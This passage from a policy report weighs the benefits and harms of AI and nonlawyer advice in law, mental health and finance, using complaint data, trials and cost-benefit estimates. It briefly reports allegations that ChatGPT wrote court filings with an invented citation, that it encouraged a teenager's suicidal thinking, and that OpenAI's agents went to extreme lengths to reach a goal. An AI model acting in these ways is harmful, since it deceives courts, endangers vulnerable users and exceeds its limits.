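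According to the legal news site LawNext, Stanford's 2025 report found 20 complaints by April 2025 and a "harm-to-service ratio" of about 1 in 5,869. At that rate, 20 complaints would mean about 117,400 services, close to what the sandbox would have delivered by then at its late-2023 pace. The ratio therefore probably counts all 20 complaints, including any about a provider's manner, so "complaint-to-service ratio" would be a better name.

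| Up to | Complaints | Services | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2022 | 11 | about 23,400 | 1 in 2,123 |
| January 2024 | 14 | 76,216 | 1 in 5,444 |
| April 2025 | 20 | about 117,400 (implied) | 1 in 5,869 |

These running totals obscure a sharp drop in the complaint rate. Between June 2022 and January 2024, the office recorded only three new complaints in about 52,900 services, or one in 17,600. At the earlier rate, there would have been about 25. The drop is too large to be due to chance, and even if the January 2024 total was really 19, the rate fell by two-thirds.

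The services may have become safer, or the shift from wills towards business, military and immigration work may have brought in clients with less to complain about. Clients may also have become less likely to complain when something went wrong. Complaint counts don't show which of these happened.

### Why harmed clients don't complain

Clients can complain about bad advice only if they know it was bad. Suppose an adviser tells the tenant with the overstated notice to pay the full $1,800. She pays, keeps her home and thanks the adviser, unaware that she has lost $600. People who suffer Utah's second harm, failing to use a right through ignorance, rarely notice it.

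A client then has to know where to complain. Sandbox providers must tell clients how to contact the office, but few people have heard of it. Cornett and colleagues tested several of the office's public documents, though not the complaint form, and found that they required college-level reading skills.

Some losses also surface too late to appear in the pilot's complaint data. Wills were among the sandbox's most common services early on. The heirs who lose money because of a badly drafted will were never the provider's customers, and many may not find the mistake until after the pilot ends in 2027.

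### Correcting for the reporting rate

The reporting rate is the share of harmed people who complain to the regulator. An analyst who knew it could estimate the true harm rate:

**Harm rate = harm-related complaints ÷ (services × reporting rate)**

The table applies the formula to the nine complaints. The last column uses clients instead of services, because clients bought an average of about 2.5 services each. This gives roughly 30,000 clients by January 2024.

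| Reporting rate | Calculation | Harm per service | Harmed clients | Share of clients harmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9 ÷ (76,216 × 0.10) | 0.12% | 90 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 9 ÷ (76,216 × 0.01) | 1.2% | 900 | 3% |
| 0.1% | 9 ÷ (76,216 × 0.001) | 12% | 9,000 | 30% |

The share of clients is the better number to compare with a break-even harm rate because both are rates per user. The break-even rate in the invented example was 6.5 percent, and the sandbox's harm rate would be below that if at least one in about 220 harmed clients complained.

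Chance matters much less than the reporting rate. With nine complaints, the 95 percent confidence interval for the expected number runs from about 4 to 17, roughly a factor of two either way, whereas the reporting rates in the table differ by a factor of 100.

The available evidence suggests that the reporting rate is low but does not show how low. The legal needs surveys found that people describe few of their legal problems as legal. Someone who thinks of an eviction as bad luck seems unlikely to report bad advice about it to a legal regulator.

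Enforcement of Utah's consumer privacy law also depends on complaints. The Utah Attorney General reported that there were 32 complaints under the law in about 18 months, one of which led to a referral for enforcement, and blamed the limited enforcement on a lack of complaints. Nobody knows how many violations there were, so these figures don't give a reporting rate either.

The sandbox's audits are a rough check on the complaint data. Auditors examined three providers, all of which used nonlawyers or software under a lawyer's oversight. They found no "material or substantial harm" and judged the services at least satisfactory. If each audit covered the standard 20 files, the auditors read 60 files in total.

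If 12 percent of services caused harm that a lawyer could see in the file, the chance of finding none in 60 random files would be about 1 in 2,000. At a harm rate of 4.9 percent, it would be 1 in 20. Taken at face value, the audits suggest that fewer than about 5 percent of services caused harm and that at least about 1 in 400 harmed clients complained.

The audits are better evidence than the complaints, but the sample is weak. Each provider gathers the files for its own audit and could leave out the worst ones. A file also contains only what the client told the adviser. On the other hand, the court can order an audit in response to complaints, so the audited providers may have been worse than average.

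### Complaints about lawyers

Whether the sandbox's rate of one harm-related complaint in 8,468 services is too high depends on how often lawyers harm their clients, and no comparable figure exists for lawyers. IAALS's *Alternative Business Structures in the U.S.* explains that the Utah State Bar doesn't record how many services lawyers provide. The bar does record complaints, and in 2023 there were 631 for 9,432 active lawyers, or about one for every 15.

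In 2022, Engstrom and colleagues tried to convert complaints per lawyer into complaints per service. They took a national estimate, also one complaint for every 15 lawyers, and used legal aid data to estimate that a lawyer provides about 215 services a year. They concluded that lawyers draw about one complaint per 2,150 services. But their figures give one complaint per 3,225 services (15 × 215). A rate of one in 2,150 would require one complaint for every ten lawyers.

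The slip affects the conclusion because the sandbox's complaint rate at the time was one in 2,123 services, about the same as the published estimate for lawyers. With the corrected estimate, the sandbox drew about 1.5 times as many complaints per service as lawyers did. By January 2024, its rate had fallen to one in 5,444, well below the estimate for lawyers.

Neither result deserves much weight. Legal aid lawyers handle many short matters, and private lawyers may handle far fewer. If the average were 50 services a year, lawyers would receive one complaint per 750 services and look much worse than the sandbox. Reporting rates probably differ too. Most sandbox services involved a licensed lawyer, so some unhappy clients may have complained to the lawyers' disciplinary office instead, and the sandbox's count would not include them.

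### Arizona's investor-owned firms

Arizona is an example of how official records can miss harm. Since 2021 it has let people who aren't lawyers own law firms, though lawyers still do nearly all the legal work. Stanford's 2025 report found "remarkably little evidence of consumer harm" there. By then, two firms and their compliance lawyers had faced formal discipline over procedure and oversight.

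Early in 2026 the *Arizona Republic* published an investigation by Laura Gersony. According to LawNext's summary, clients, private plaintiffs or authorities had accused more than a dozen licensed firms of harming clients or breaking consumer protection laws. Alabama prosecutors were investigating one firm's link to what they called a deceptive scheme aimed at car accident victims. A Texas woman settled with a second firm, which she had accused of illegal robocalls. A federal judge in California accused a third firm of luring authors out of a class-action settlement under misleading conditions.

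The Stanford researchers relied on published disciplinary orders, while Gersony interviewed clients and read court records. At least half of the licensed firms do business outside Arizona, and a car accident victim in Alabama has no obvious reason to complain to an Arizona regulator. The harm may never have appeared in those orders.

The regulator may also have had reasons not to look. The *Republic* found that several members of the committee that advises the court on licences also earn money advising applicants. Arizona's chief justice, Ann Timmer, rejected the idea that the court should monitor firms constantly, saying "We don't have the capacity to do that." In February 2026 the court's regulators nevertheless backed rules that would restrict firms that operate as call centres and make clear that the licences are meant to benefit Arizonans.

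The legal ethics blog post *New report on Arizona program on alternative business structures* (2026) treats the investigation as confirming what opponents of investor ownership had feared. Natalie Knowlton, one of the Stanford researchers, told LawNext that people should take the allegations seriously, but that she had "yet to see any data" on whether investor-owned firms harm clients more often than other firms.

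Arizona had licensed 136 firms by April 2025, so roughly one in ten faces accusations of some kind. Knowlton is right that there is no matching figure for ordinary firms in the same line of work. About half of the licensed firms planned to take personal injury or similar cases, including 14 of the 17 clearly owned by litigation funders, venture capital or private equity. Lawyer-owned injury firms that advertise nationally may face accusations just as often.

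Her point applies equally to the programme's supporters. IAALS acknowledged that it couldn't compare complaints about the two kinds of firm, yet concluded that investor ownership "has not led to an increase in consumer harm". Its data, which consist of 24 charges against the licensed firms, can't support that conclusion. For 11 of the charges, the records don't define the type of misconduct.

Researchers could use court dockets, which name the firms, to count client lawsuits and enforcement actions per 1,000 injury cases for investor-owned firms and for lawyer-owned firms that advertise in the same states. The comparison would be about who owns a law firm, not whether nonlawyers or software can give good advice. More generally, Arizona shows that a regulator's records can contain almost no evidence of harm because few victims contact it.

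### Harm to people who aren't clients

All the harms Utah defines are harms to the client. When advice harms someone else, the client may be satisfied, and consumer complaint forms don't cover the person who was harmed. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI* is the most prominent example involving an AI assistant.

Graciela Dela Torre, a former claimant, used ChatGPT to try to reopen her settlement with the insurer Nippon Life. According to Kalish, Nippon Life alleges that she brought two lawsuits with more than 60 filings and a subpoena, all written by ChatGPT. The insurer says these documents included an invented legal citation and unsupported accusations against one of its lawyers.

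Nippon accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, interfering with the settlement and helping Dela Torre to abuse the legal process. Nippon bases the licensing claim on Illinois's older statute about unlicensed individuals. Kalish points out that the state's 1917 ban on corporations selling legal services looks like a better fit, but Nippon didn't use it.

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. It describes ChatGPT as a helpful tool that improves access to justice, and argues that a system that predicts text can't have the knowledge or intent that Nippon's claims require. Nippon replies that the defendant is OpenAI, which is responsible for its product. It also alleges that OpenAI knew about the conversations because it monitors chats. Nippon has also cited OpenAI's account of a security incident, which described the company's AI agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal and willing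 to go to extreme lengths. The case was still pending in October 2026.

Whatever the court decides about liability, one case can't show how often this happens, but it does suggest how large the cost can be. If each of 60 filings cost the other side $1,000 to answer, the total would be $60,000. If one in every 860 uses led to such a case, the average third-party harm would be about $70 per use, the level at which the ban in the invented example breaks even. If one in 100,000 did, the average would be 60 cents.

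Courts also bear some of the harm, since a judge has to read every filing. Shah and Levy's count of docket entries measures this harm much better than any complaint system could, although it can't show which filings AI caused or which were useful.

### Better ways to measure harm

Regulators could replace or supplement complaints with several other measures. Each one catches something that the others miss.

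| Method | Can find harm the client never noticed | Can find harm to other people | Shows what happened after the advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complaints | No | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Audits of case files | Yes | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Mystery shopping | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Expert review of conversations | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Matching users to court records | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the problem reaches court |
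| Incident reports by companies | If the company looks | Sometimes | Sometimes |

Audits would be much more informative if the regulator picked the files at random. If auditors read 300 random files and found no harm, the regulator could be 95 percent confident that the harm rate was below 1 percent. Utah charges providers $2,000 for an audit of 20 files. At that rate, 300 files would cost about $30,000, compared with the $384,000 a year spent running the office.

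**Mystery shopping** means sending testers who pose as clients with problems whose answers are known, as researchers did in the study of English advice charities. It suits AI assistants because a tester can ask the same question hundreds of times at little cost. But the British medical trial found that chatbots playing patients did far better than real people, so a regulator that tests with software, or with experts who know which facts matter, will overestimate an assistant's safety. Using members of the public as testers would be fairer.

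Experts can review a random sample of AI conversations, which is rarely possible with human advisers because most of them don't keep transcripts. If lawyers read 1,000 random legal conversations and found harmful answers in 3 percent, the margin of error would be about one percentage point, small enough to distinguish 3 percent from a break-even rate of 6.5 percent.

Reviewers see only what the user typed, though, so an answer that leaves out the tenant's $600 payment could look correct to them if she never mentioned it. A bad answer also does no harm if the user ignores it, so the share of bad answers isn't the same as the share of harmed users.

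Privacy is a bigger obstacle. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports a proposed class action by two ChatGPT users, who allege that outside companies review conversations without users' consent. To protect privacy, Utah's audits remove details that identify clients. An operator could also ask permission, but people who agree to let a stranger read about their legal problems may differ from those who refuse.

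Matching users to court records would show how their cases ended and how much work they made for opponents and judges. This method needs a comparison group, and it misses problems that never reach court, such as when a tenant moves out because of bad advice before her landlord sues.

**Incident reports** make the company responsible for telling the regulator about harm. Utah already requires them in a separate sandbox for businesses in general. Under the statute as published by FindLaw, a participant that fails to report an incident can be removed from the programme immediately. Participants must also give the state a written account of any harm to consumers, lawsuits and complaints within 30 days of leaving. A similar rule for AI assistants would bring cases like Dela Torre's to a regulator's attention without a user having to complain. But an operator usually doesn't learn what happened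 after a conversation ended, and it will have nothing to report if it never investigates.

A regulator could make its complaint data usable by combining them with one of the more expensive methods, such as random audits. If the audits found harm in 2 percent of services, about 1,500 of the 76,216 services would have caused harm, and the nine complaints would mean a reporting rate of about 0.6 percent. The regulator could then use that rate to estimate harm from each month's complaints at almost no cost. It would have to repeat the audits every year or two because the reporting rate could change, as it may have when complaints fell after June 2022.

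## The same method applied to mental health and financial advice

Mental health and financial advice raise the same question as law, but the strengths of the evidence differ. In mental health, a randomised trial has measured the benefit of one chatbot, but the worst harm is too rare for any trial to measure. In finance, the UK regulator estimated how many people went without advice and the monetary value of what they were losing, then relaxed its rule.

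### Untreated mental illness

The US government estimates every year how many adults have untreated mental illness, which makes the first step easier than it is in law. Its National Survey on Drug Use and Health estimated that 61.5 million adults had a mental illness in 2024 and that about 52 percent of them received treatment, leaving about 29 million untreated.

This figure has some of the same weaknesses as the justice gap. The survey uses answers about distress and daily functioning to estimate who is ill, so it includes people who didn't want treatment and people who would have recovered without it. It also counts someone as treated after a single appointment or prescription, so it misses people who got too little treatment.

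### What the Therabot trial measured

*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau) tested Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built to provide therapy. The researchers used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to Therabot, with daily prompts to use it for four weeks, and the other 104 to a waiting list.

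Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51 percent among users with depression and 31 percent among those with anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19 percent among those at risk of an eating disorder.

The loss formula should use a figure smaller than 51 percent, because people on the waiting list improved too. After eight weeks, depression scores had fallen by 7.9 points with Therabot and by 4.2 points without it. So about 53 percent of the improvement would probably have happened anyway, and the chatbot's effect was 3.7 points. If the 51 percent figure covers the same eight weeks, Therabot itself reduced symptoms by about 24 percent (51 × 3.7 ÷ 7.9). That is still a large effect, similar to the usual result in trials comparing human therapists with a waiting list.

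A waiting list is a fair comparison for people who would otherwise get no help, but not for people who would otherwise see a therapist or talk to ChatGPT. People who know they are waiting may also put off looking for other help, which would inflate the measured effect.

### Why the trial says little about ChatGPT

Staff monitored users' conversations with Therabot and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate response, such as medical advice. They intervened about once for every four users. Because the trial measured the chatbot and its staff together, it can't show what would have happened without monitoring.

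The researchers who tested Therabot didn't extend their results to other products. *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) reports their view that companion chatbots can be highly engaging but haven't been trained or evaluated to treat clinical-level symptoms. *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* (National Elf Service) lists their three explanations for Therabot's success: it draws on proven therapies, is available at any time, and converses naturally. ChatGPT is also available at any time and converses naturally, but it wasn't built as a therapy.

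Later evidence doesn't fill the gap. Campellone (2025) tested a generative AI tool from Woebot Health in a randomised study, but the tool was another purpose-built product with guardrails. In a four-week trial in 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT in different ways. Heavier users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, but lonely people may use ChatGPT more, and the trial had no group without a chatbot. No large trial seems to have compared a general assistant with no assistant among people who have a mental illness.

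A ban on AI therapy mainly removes purpose-built products, as it did with the therapy app Ash in Illinois, and their users may switch to general assistants. The more dangerous those assistants are, the worse it is to remove only the specialist products.

### Deaths, and harms too rare for a trial

Missoula Current reports that several young people have died by suicide after interacting with chatbots. In 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its characters. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thinking. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

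Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits from several families, according to Intelligibberish's *After Teen Suicides, States Are Racing to Regulate AI Mental Health Chatbots* (2026), so no court will decide whether the chatbot caused those deaths.

Lawsuits can show that a product behaved badly, but not how often it causes harm. About 14 per 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year, or about 14,000 in a group of 100 million. Many of those people will have used a chatbot, whether or not it contributed. Lawsuits also leave out any suicides that chatbots prevent.

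Even a very low rate of extra deaths could decide whether a tool does more good than harm. If a tool is worth $500 to its average user and a life is valued at $13 million, close to the figure the US Department of Transportation uses, one extra death per 26,000 users would cancel the whole benefit ($13 million ÷ $500).

Even with a trial much larger than Therabot's, researchers would struggle to separate the extra deaths from those that would have happened anyway. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 14 to 18 deaths per 100,000, they would have to follow about 1.7 million people in each group for a year.

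Irreversible harm also limits what a regulator can do after a mistake. If an assistant costs a tenant $600, someone can pay her back, but closing a dangerous therapy tool can't compensate the people who died. Allowing tools first and correcting mistakes later is therefore much riskier in therapy than in law. Withholding help can also cause irreversible harm, since untreated depression kills people. If the tool prevented one death per 26,000 users, its average value per user would double to $1,000.

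Nobody can measure the deaths directly, so researchers need to study something more common. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people. Clinicians could review a random sample of those conversations and count how often the assistant responded dangerously. The count would show whether one product or version was safer than another, though it wouldn't give a death rate.

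It would also help to know who is at risk. If minors were a tenth of users and accounted for all the extra deaths, barring them from the tool would prevent those deaths and lose about a tenth of the benefit.

### What the seven states prohibit

The seven states that Ruder counts as banning AI therapy chatbots have passed quite different laws.

| State | Starts | What the law prohibits | What it allows |
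| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nevada | July 2025 | Offering AI programmed to provide what would be professional mental health care | Administrative use by professionals |
| Illinois | August 2025 | Offering therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it | Support tasks for professionals; peer support, religious counselling and self-help materials |
| Tennessee | July 2026 | AI that claims to be a qualified mental health professional | Chatbots that make no such claim |
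| Maine | July 2026 | AI therapy without a licensed professional, as an unfair trade practice | AI therapy that involves a licensed professional |
| Colorado | August 2026 | AI therapy chatbots, and some uses of AI by licensed therapists | Other uses by licensed therapists |
| Vermont | Enacted June 2026 | Companies offering mental health services, including through AI, without a professional | AI whose services a professional first reviews and approves; approved research |
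| Rhode Island | January 2027 | Much the same as Vermont | Much the same as Vermont |

*5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) gives details for Maine and Colorado, DHInsights (2026) gives them for Vermont and Rhode Island, and DLA Piper quotes the Illinois Act.

Tennessee's law penalises only false claims to professional status, at $5,000 per violation, as Appalach-AI's *Tennessee Bans AI Mental Health Chatbots* explains despite its title. The law, which passed both chambers unanimously, is a title protection like the amended New York bill S7263, not a ban. Rhode Island's law had not taken effect, so at most five bans were in force in early December 2026.

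Other counts differ because they are based on different definitions. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* (2026) listed five states in April, including Idaho and Utah. Utah lets therapy chatbots operate if they protect users' health information and make certain disclosures, according to Newsday. Lopopolo (2026) points out in *U.S. states are all over the map* that the same product can be legal in one state and expose its maker to prosecution in another.

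None of the seven states appears to have published an estimate of how many residents would lose help. The stated purpose of Illinois's Act is to protect people from unqualified providers, including AI systems, while respecting access to community and faith-based support. The Act doesn't mention people who use software because they can't get a therapist. Legislators may have discussed these people in hearings, but the exemptions don't help them.

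Vermont's research exemption is the most useful provision for anyone who wants better evidence. Researchers at Dartmouth, in neighboring New Hampshire, could include Vermonters in an approved trial of Therabot. Even if the trial succeeded, they couldn't offer Therabot to Vermonters without a professional, because the exemption covers only research.

### The UK's advice gap

In the UK, financial firms have long faced a boundary much like the one between legal information and legal advice. They could give generic guidance, or recommend a product after fully assessing the customer's circumstances. The assessment is expensive, so some firms turn away customers with less than £50,000 to £100,000 to invest. Firms told their regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), that they avoided offering anything between generic guidance and a full recommendation because they might have to pay compensation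 for giving unauthorised advice.

In 2024, 8.6 percent of UK adults took regulated financial advice, and 59 percent had used no support of any kind in the past year for decisions about investments or pensions. The FCA used survey data to identify people whose finances suggested they needed help. It found 7.0 million who had at least £10,000 they could invest but no investments and no adviser. Another 5.3 million had investments that might not suit them, for instance because they had no emergency savings. The FCA's final policy statement, *Supporting consumers’ pensions and investment decisions* (2025), puts the total number of underserved people at about 23 million.

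This measures lost benefit better than the justice gap does, because it depends on how people are doing rather than on whether they saw a professional. But it relies on the regulator's view of what people should do with their money. Among people who had never invested, 29 percent said one reason was that they were satisfied with the interest on their savings.

The FCA responded by creating a category called targeted support, which began on 6 April 2026. An authorised firm defines a group of customers with a shared need and prepares a suggestion for that group. For example, a bank might suggest a particular low-cost fund to customers who hold more than £10,000 in cash and have no expensive debts. The firm doesn't have to assess each customer in full, but it must label the service as targeted support and monitor the results. The FCA considered letting advisers earn commission from investment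 products again, but decided this would make their advice worse.

### The FCA's calculation

The FCA's cost-benefit analysis follows the same steps as the loss formula. These are its central estimates for a ten-year period.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who get support they would otherwise lack | 22.9 million − 1.1 million | 21.8 million |
| People who act on it | 21.8 million × 15% | 3.27 million |
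| Average gain for those who act | £37,370 × 6% | £2,242 |
| Total gain per year | (3.27 million ÷ 10) × £2,242 | about £732 million |
| People harmed per year | (3.27 million ÷ 10) × 6% | about 19,600 |
| Cost of that harm per year | 19,600 × £563.90 | about £11 million |

The 1.1 million in the first row is the counterfactual, the number of people the FCA expects would have moved to automated advice services anyway. The FCA estimates a net benefit of £5.7 billion over ten years, with a range from £0.7 billion to £39.9 billion. The range is wide mainly because the share of people who act on a suggestion could be anywhere from 7 to 45 percent.

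The 6 percent gain in wealth looks like the weakest estimate. It comes from research that found people who took full financial advice were up to 10 percent wealthier in the following years than those who didn't. People who take advice tend to be older and richer, so the difference may come from the same selection bias that distorted studies of lawyers. Targeted support is also cheaper and less personal than the advice in that research. And some of the gain comes from moving cash into shares, which earn more on average but can lose money, so the gain is worth less to someone who dislikes risk.

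The policy's benefits would still cover its costs if the research overstated the effect of advice more than tenfold. The yearly costs are about £25 million for firms to run the service, £9 million for customers' time, £11 million for harm and £4 million for set-up, a total of £49 million. (Product fees pass from customers to firms and cancel out.) The people who act each year have about £12.2 billion between them, so a gain of about 0.4 percent would cover that total.

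The FCA may have underestimated how much help people would have had anyway. It extrapolated from the 800,000 people who used automated advice services in 2024, a figure that excludes people who now ask ChatGPT about their savings. If a quarter of the 21.8 million would otherwise get equally good suggestions from a general assistant, the yearly gain would fall from £732 million to £549 million.

Harm barely affects the result because the FCA values it at £563.90 per person, the average compensation that firms paid for investment complaints. Even if every user who acted suffered that loss, the average gain would be larger. But such an average can include a few people who lose most of their retirement savings.

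The FCA's inputs also include an estimate of the reporting rate (the share of harmed customers who complain), which Utah's regulator lacks. The harm rate came from a survey that asked customers about problems with investments or advice, and the complaint rate came from firms' records. The central scenario has 408 complaints a year from about 19,600 harmed customers, a reporting rate of 2.1 percent. The other two scenarios imply 0.7 and 6.3 percent.

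If 2.1 percent of harmed clients complained, the nine harm-related complaints in Utah's sandbox would mean about 430 harmed clients out of roughly 30,000, or 1.4 percent. If only 0.7 percent complained, about 4.3 percent of clients would have been harmed. Utah's true reporting rate is probably lower than the UK's, because UK customers can win money by complaining and Utah's office doesn't resolve individual complaints.

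### The objection, and the first eight months

The Financial Inclusion and Markets Centre's *FCA consultation CP25/17 on ‘targeted support’* (2025) supported the FCA's aim but argued that targeted support would weaken consumer protection and limit people's access to compensation. The concern is reasonable because a suggestion only has to suit the group, so a customer it didn't suit may find it harder to win a complaint. Respondents also worried that large firms would steer customers towards their own products. The FCA replied that it would monitor competition, and it kept a £500,000 minimum capital requirement, which protects customers but makes it harder for small firms to enter the market.

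Fewer firms have joined than the FCA expected in its central estimate of 96. Panayi reports in *FCA reveals 13 firms applied for targeted support authorisation* that two firms had authorisation on launch day, and that 13 had applied and seven had received it by the start of July. Those seven include large companies such as Aviva, Vanguard and Legal & General, so they may already reach many of the people the FCA had in mind.

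Barclays joined in September with what Professional Adviser's *Barclays receives targeted support authorisation* (2026) calls a "carefully controlled rollout". The savings app Plum received authorisation in October, and Professional Adviser's *Plum approved for targeted support as it eyes advice market* (2026) reports that it will deliver its support through AI. Software can therefore give this kind of financial recommendation in the UK if an authorised firm is responsible for it, whereas Illinois requires a licensed person to conduct therapy.

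The FCA hasn't yet published how many customers have used targeted support or how they fared. It plans a review within two years of opening applications, covering how many firms take part, how many customers use the service and what kinds of suggestions firms make. It says it "may" then examine whether customers' outcomes are improving. The 6 percent gain could remain untested, although firms could test it cheaply by offering the service to a random half of eligible customers first.

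### Law, mental health and finance compared

The table compares the evidence for each step and marks the weakest in each field. In finance, the weakest evidence is on AI quality, because nobody seems to have measured how well people invest after asking an AI assistant. Uncertainty about the gain from advice matters less, because the FCA's conclusion would hold even if the gain were much smaller than it assumed.

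| Step | Law | Mental health | Finance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Need | Between 31 and 92 percent of problems, depending on the definition | 48 percent of US adults with a mental illness got no treatment | About 23 million underserved UK adults, judged by their finances |
| Value of human help | Randomised trials, with effects from none to about 30 better outcomes per 100 | Many trials of therapists, on standard symptom scales | Wealth comparisons, open to selection bias |
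| Quality of AI help | **Weakest.** Court records, but no trial with lay users | One good trial of a supervised chatbot, none of a general assistant against no assistant | **Weakest.** No measure of users' outcomes |
| Alternatives | 4 to 39 percent found other help in two trials | General assistants, with unknown effects | Guidance, family, social media and general assistants |
| Harm | Nine complaints and an unknown reporting rate | **Weakest.** Alleged deaths, with no rate | A survey of customers' problems, priced by compensation payments |

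## Weighing lost benefits against harms, and the evidence to require

A drug regulator can err by approving a drug that hurts patients or by keeping one off the market that would have helped them. Economists have estimated the harm from both errors in money since the 1970s, and their disputes also apply to restrictions on advice.

### What the 1962 US drug law cost

Before 1962, a company only had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before selling it in the United States. The 1962 drug amendments also made companies prove that the drug worked, removed the FDA's deadline for deciding, and gave the agency control over tests on people. Congress acted after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in Europe, although the FDA had kept it off the US market under the old law.

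Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated how the 1962 drug amendments affected consumers. To predict how many new drugs would have appeared without them, he fitted a model to the years 1948 to 1962, using the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already on sale. The model predicted about 41 new chemical compounds a year after 1962, but companies introduced about 16.

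Britain didn't pass such a law in 1962, so comparing it with the United States provides a check on the model. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new compounds as Britain in 1960–61 and 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. That is a relative fall of 54 percent, close to the 61 percent the model implies.

Having fewer new drugs is a loss only if the missing ones would have been useful. Peltzman reasoned that if advertising had fooled doctors before 1962, sales of new drugs would have fallen as doctors learned how well the drugs worked. Sales had barely fallen four years after launch, so he treated demand for the drugs as a fair measure of their value. The table gives the present value of one year's effects, in 1970 terms.

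| Effect on consumers | Calculation | $ million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit lost on drugs that never appeared | Estimated from demand | −300 to −400 |
| Higher prices because of weaker competition | $5 million a year ÷ 0.10 | −50 |
| Money not wasted on doubtful drugs | ($17.3 million − $3.4 million) ÷ (0.10 + 0.15) | +56 |
| Net effect | | −294 to −394 |

The 0.10 is a discount rate, and the 0.15 is the yearly fall in spending on drugs that experts doubted. Consumers spent about $5 billion a year on drugs, so the net loss was 6 to 8 percent of their spending. Peltzman described this loss as a tax of 5 to 10 percent.

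The evidence that the law didn't improve the average new drug is weaker than he suggests. Reviewers for the American Medical Association doubted 16 of 80 drugs introduced just before the law and 9 of 94 introduced after it, a fall from 20 to about 10 percent. He discounted the fall because it could be due to chance, but with so few drugs, a real improvement could easily look like chance. His conclusion still holds, because the waste was so small that eliminating it would not have made up for the lost benefit.

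Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* describes how officials responded at Senate hearings in 1973. The FDA testified that the number of truly important new drugs had held steady. Peltzman later replied that the agency's list of important drugs was subjective, and that an unpublished version showed a significant fall. Senator Gaylord Nelson objected that doctors' purchases don't show what a drug is worth, since doctors heavily prescribe some drugs they should hardly use. This objection is stronger for AI advice, because users seem to like inaccurate answers about as much as accurate ones.

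Nelson also demanded the name of one valuable drug that Americans lacked. An economist couldn't easily name one, since much of the estimated loss came from drugs that nobody had developed. The pharmacologist William Wardell had more success by comparing the drugs available in Britain and the United States one at a time. By 1974 the head of the FDA's drug bureau had retracted the agency's claim that Americans were missing nothing.

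Named examples can mislead too. At the hearings, Peltzman mentioned practolol, a heart drug then on sale in Britain. A few years later, Britain withdrew it from general use because it had damaged some patients' eyes and abdomens. A state that wants to know what its residents lose under a ban on AI advice would do well to use both a total that includes the missing benefits and a case-by-case comparison with a state that has no ban.

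### How sure a regulator should be

The usual statistical standard for a drug trial lets a useless drug pass 2.5 percent of the time. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, argued that the standard should depend on how bad the disease is. Their method is easiest to follow in a working paper of the same title by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015).

They scored harm from 0 for perfect health to 1 for death. Side effects scored 0.07 for every drug. The cost of rejecting a drug that works was the average severity of the disease under existing treatments, which was 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. On these numbers, a regulator should approve a drug when:

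**chance it works × severity > chance it doesn't × 0.07**

Approving a pancreatic cancer drug is right once the chance that it works exceeds 0.07 ÷ (0.07 + 0.71), or 9 percent. For a prostate cancer drug, the figure is 0.07 ÷ (0.07 + 0.05), or 58 percent. Montazerhodjat and Lo turned this into a standard for clinical trials and found that the best significance threshold was 27.9 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 percent for prostate cancer. The published version of their paper gives ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 percent and 1.2 to 1.5 percent.

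The result depends on the assumption that half the drugs entering such trials work. If only one in ten did, the best threshold for a pancreatic cancer trial of the same size would be about 8.5 percent, still more than three times the usual standard. A single score for side effects is also crude, since some cancer drugs are far more toxic than others.

A more serious omission is the effect on which drugs companies choose to test. Suppose a trial costs $50 million and approval is worth $300 million. At a 2.5 percent threshold, the expected revenue from testing a useless drug is $7.5 million, less than the trial costs, so a company won't test it. At 27.9 percent, the expected revenue is $84 million. A looser standard would therefore attract worse drugs, and the assumption that half of them work would no longer hold.

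The FDA has since drafted guidance on trials that combine new data with prior evidence. But a statistician's commentary, *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), notes that the draft's first option for setting the standard is still to limit how often ineffective drugs pass.

### Where advice differs from drugs

A drug that the FDA rejects is mostly unavailable, but an AI assistant that a state bans may still be easy to access online. An assistant can also change overnight, while a drug is still the same compound ten years after approval. If approval took five years, the version of the assistant under review would no longer exist by the time regulators reached a decision.

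Regulators also approve a drug for particular uses. An AI assistant answers questions about both parking fines and child custody, so a single approval decision would cover very different risks. But advice is much cheaper to test than a drug. Researchers can offer an assistant to a random half of a legal aid waiting list without building a factory or exposing anyone to a new chemical.

A drug company with a patent collects much of its drug's value, so it has a reason to pay for trials. The operator of a free assistant collects almost none of the value of a good answer. If a state made every operator pay for drug-style trials, assistants would probably stop giving legal advice rather than give better-tested advice.

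### Four rules for weighing gains and harms

People who agree on the facts can still disagree about a restriction, because they start from different premises.

| Rule | Premises | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
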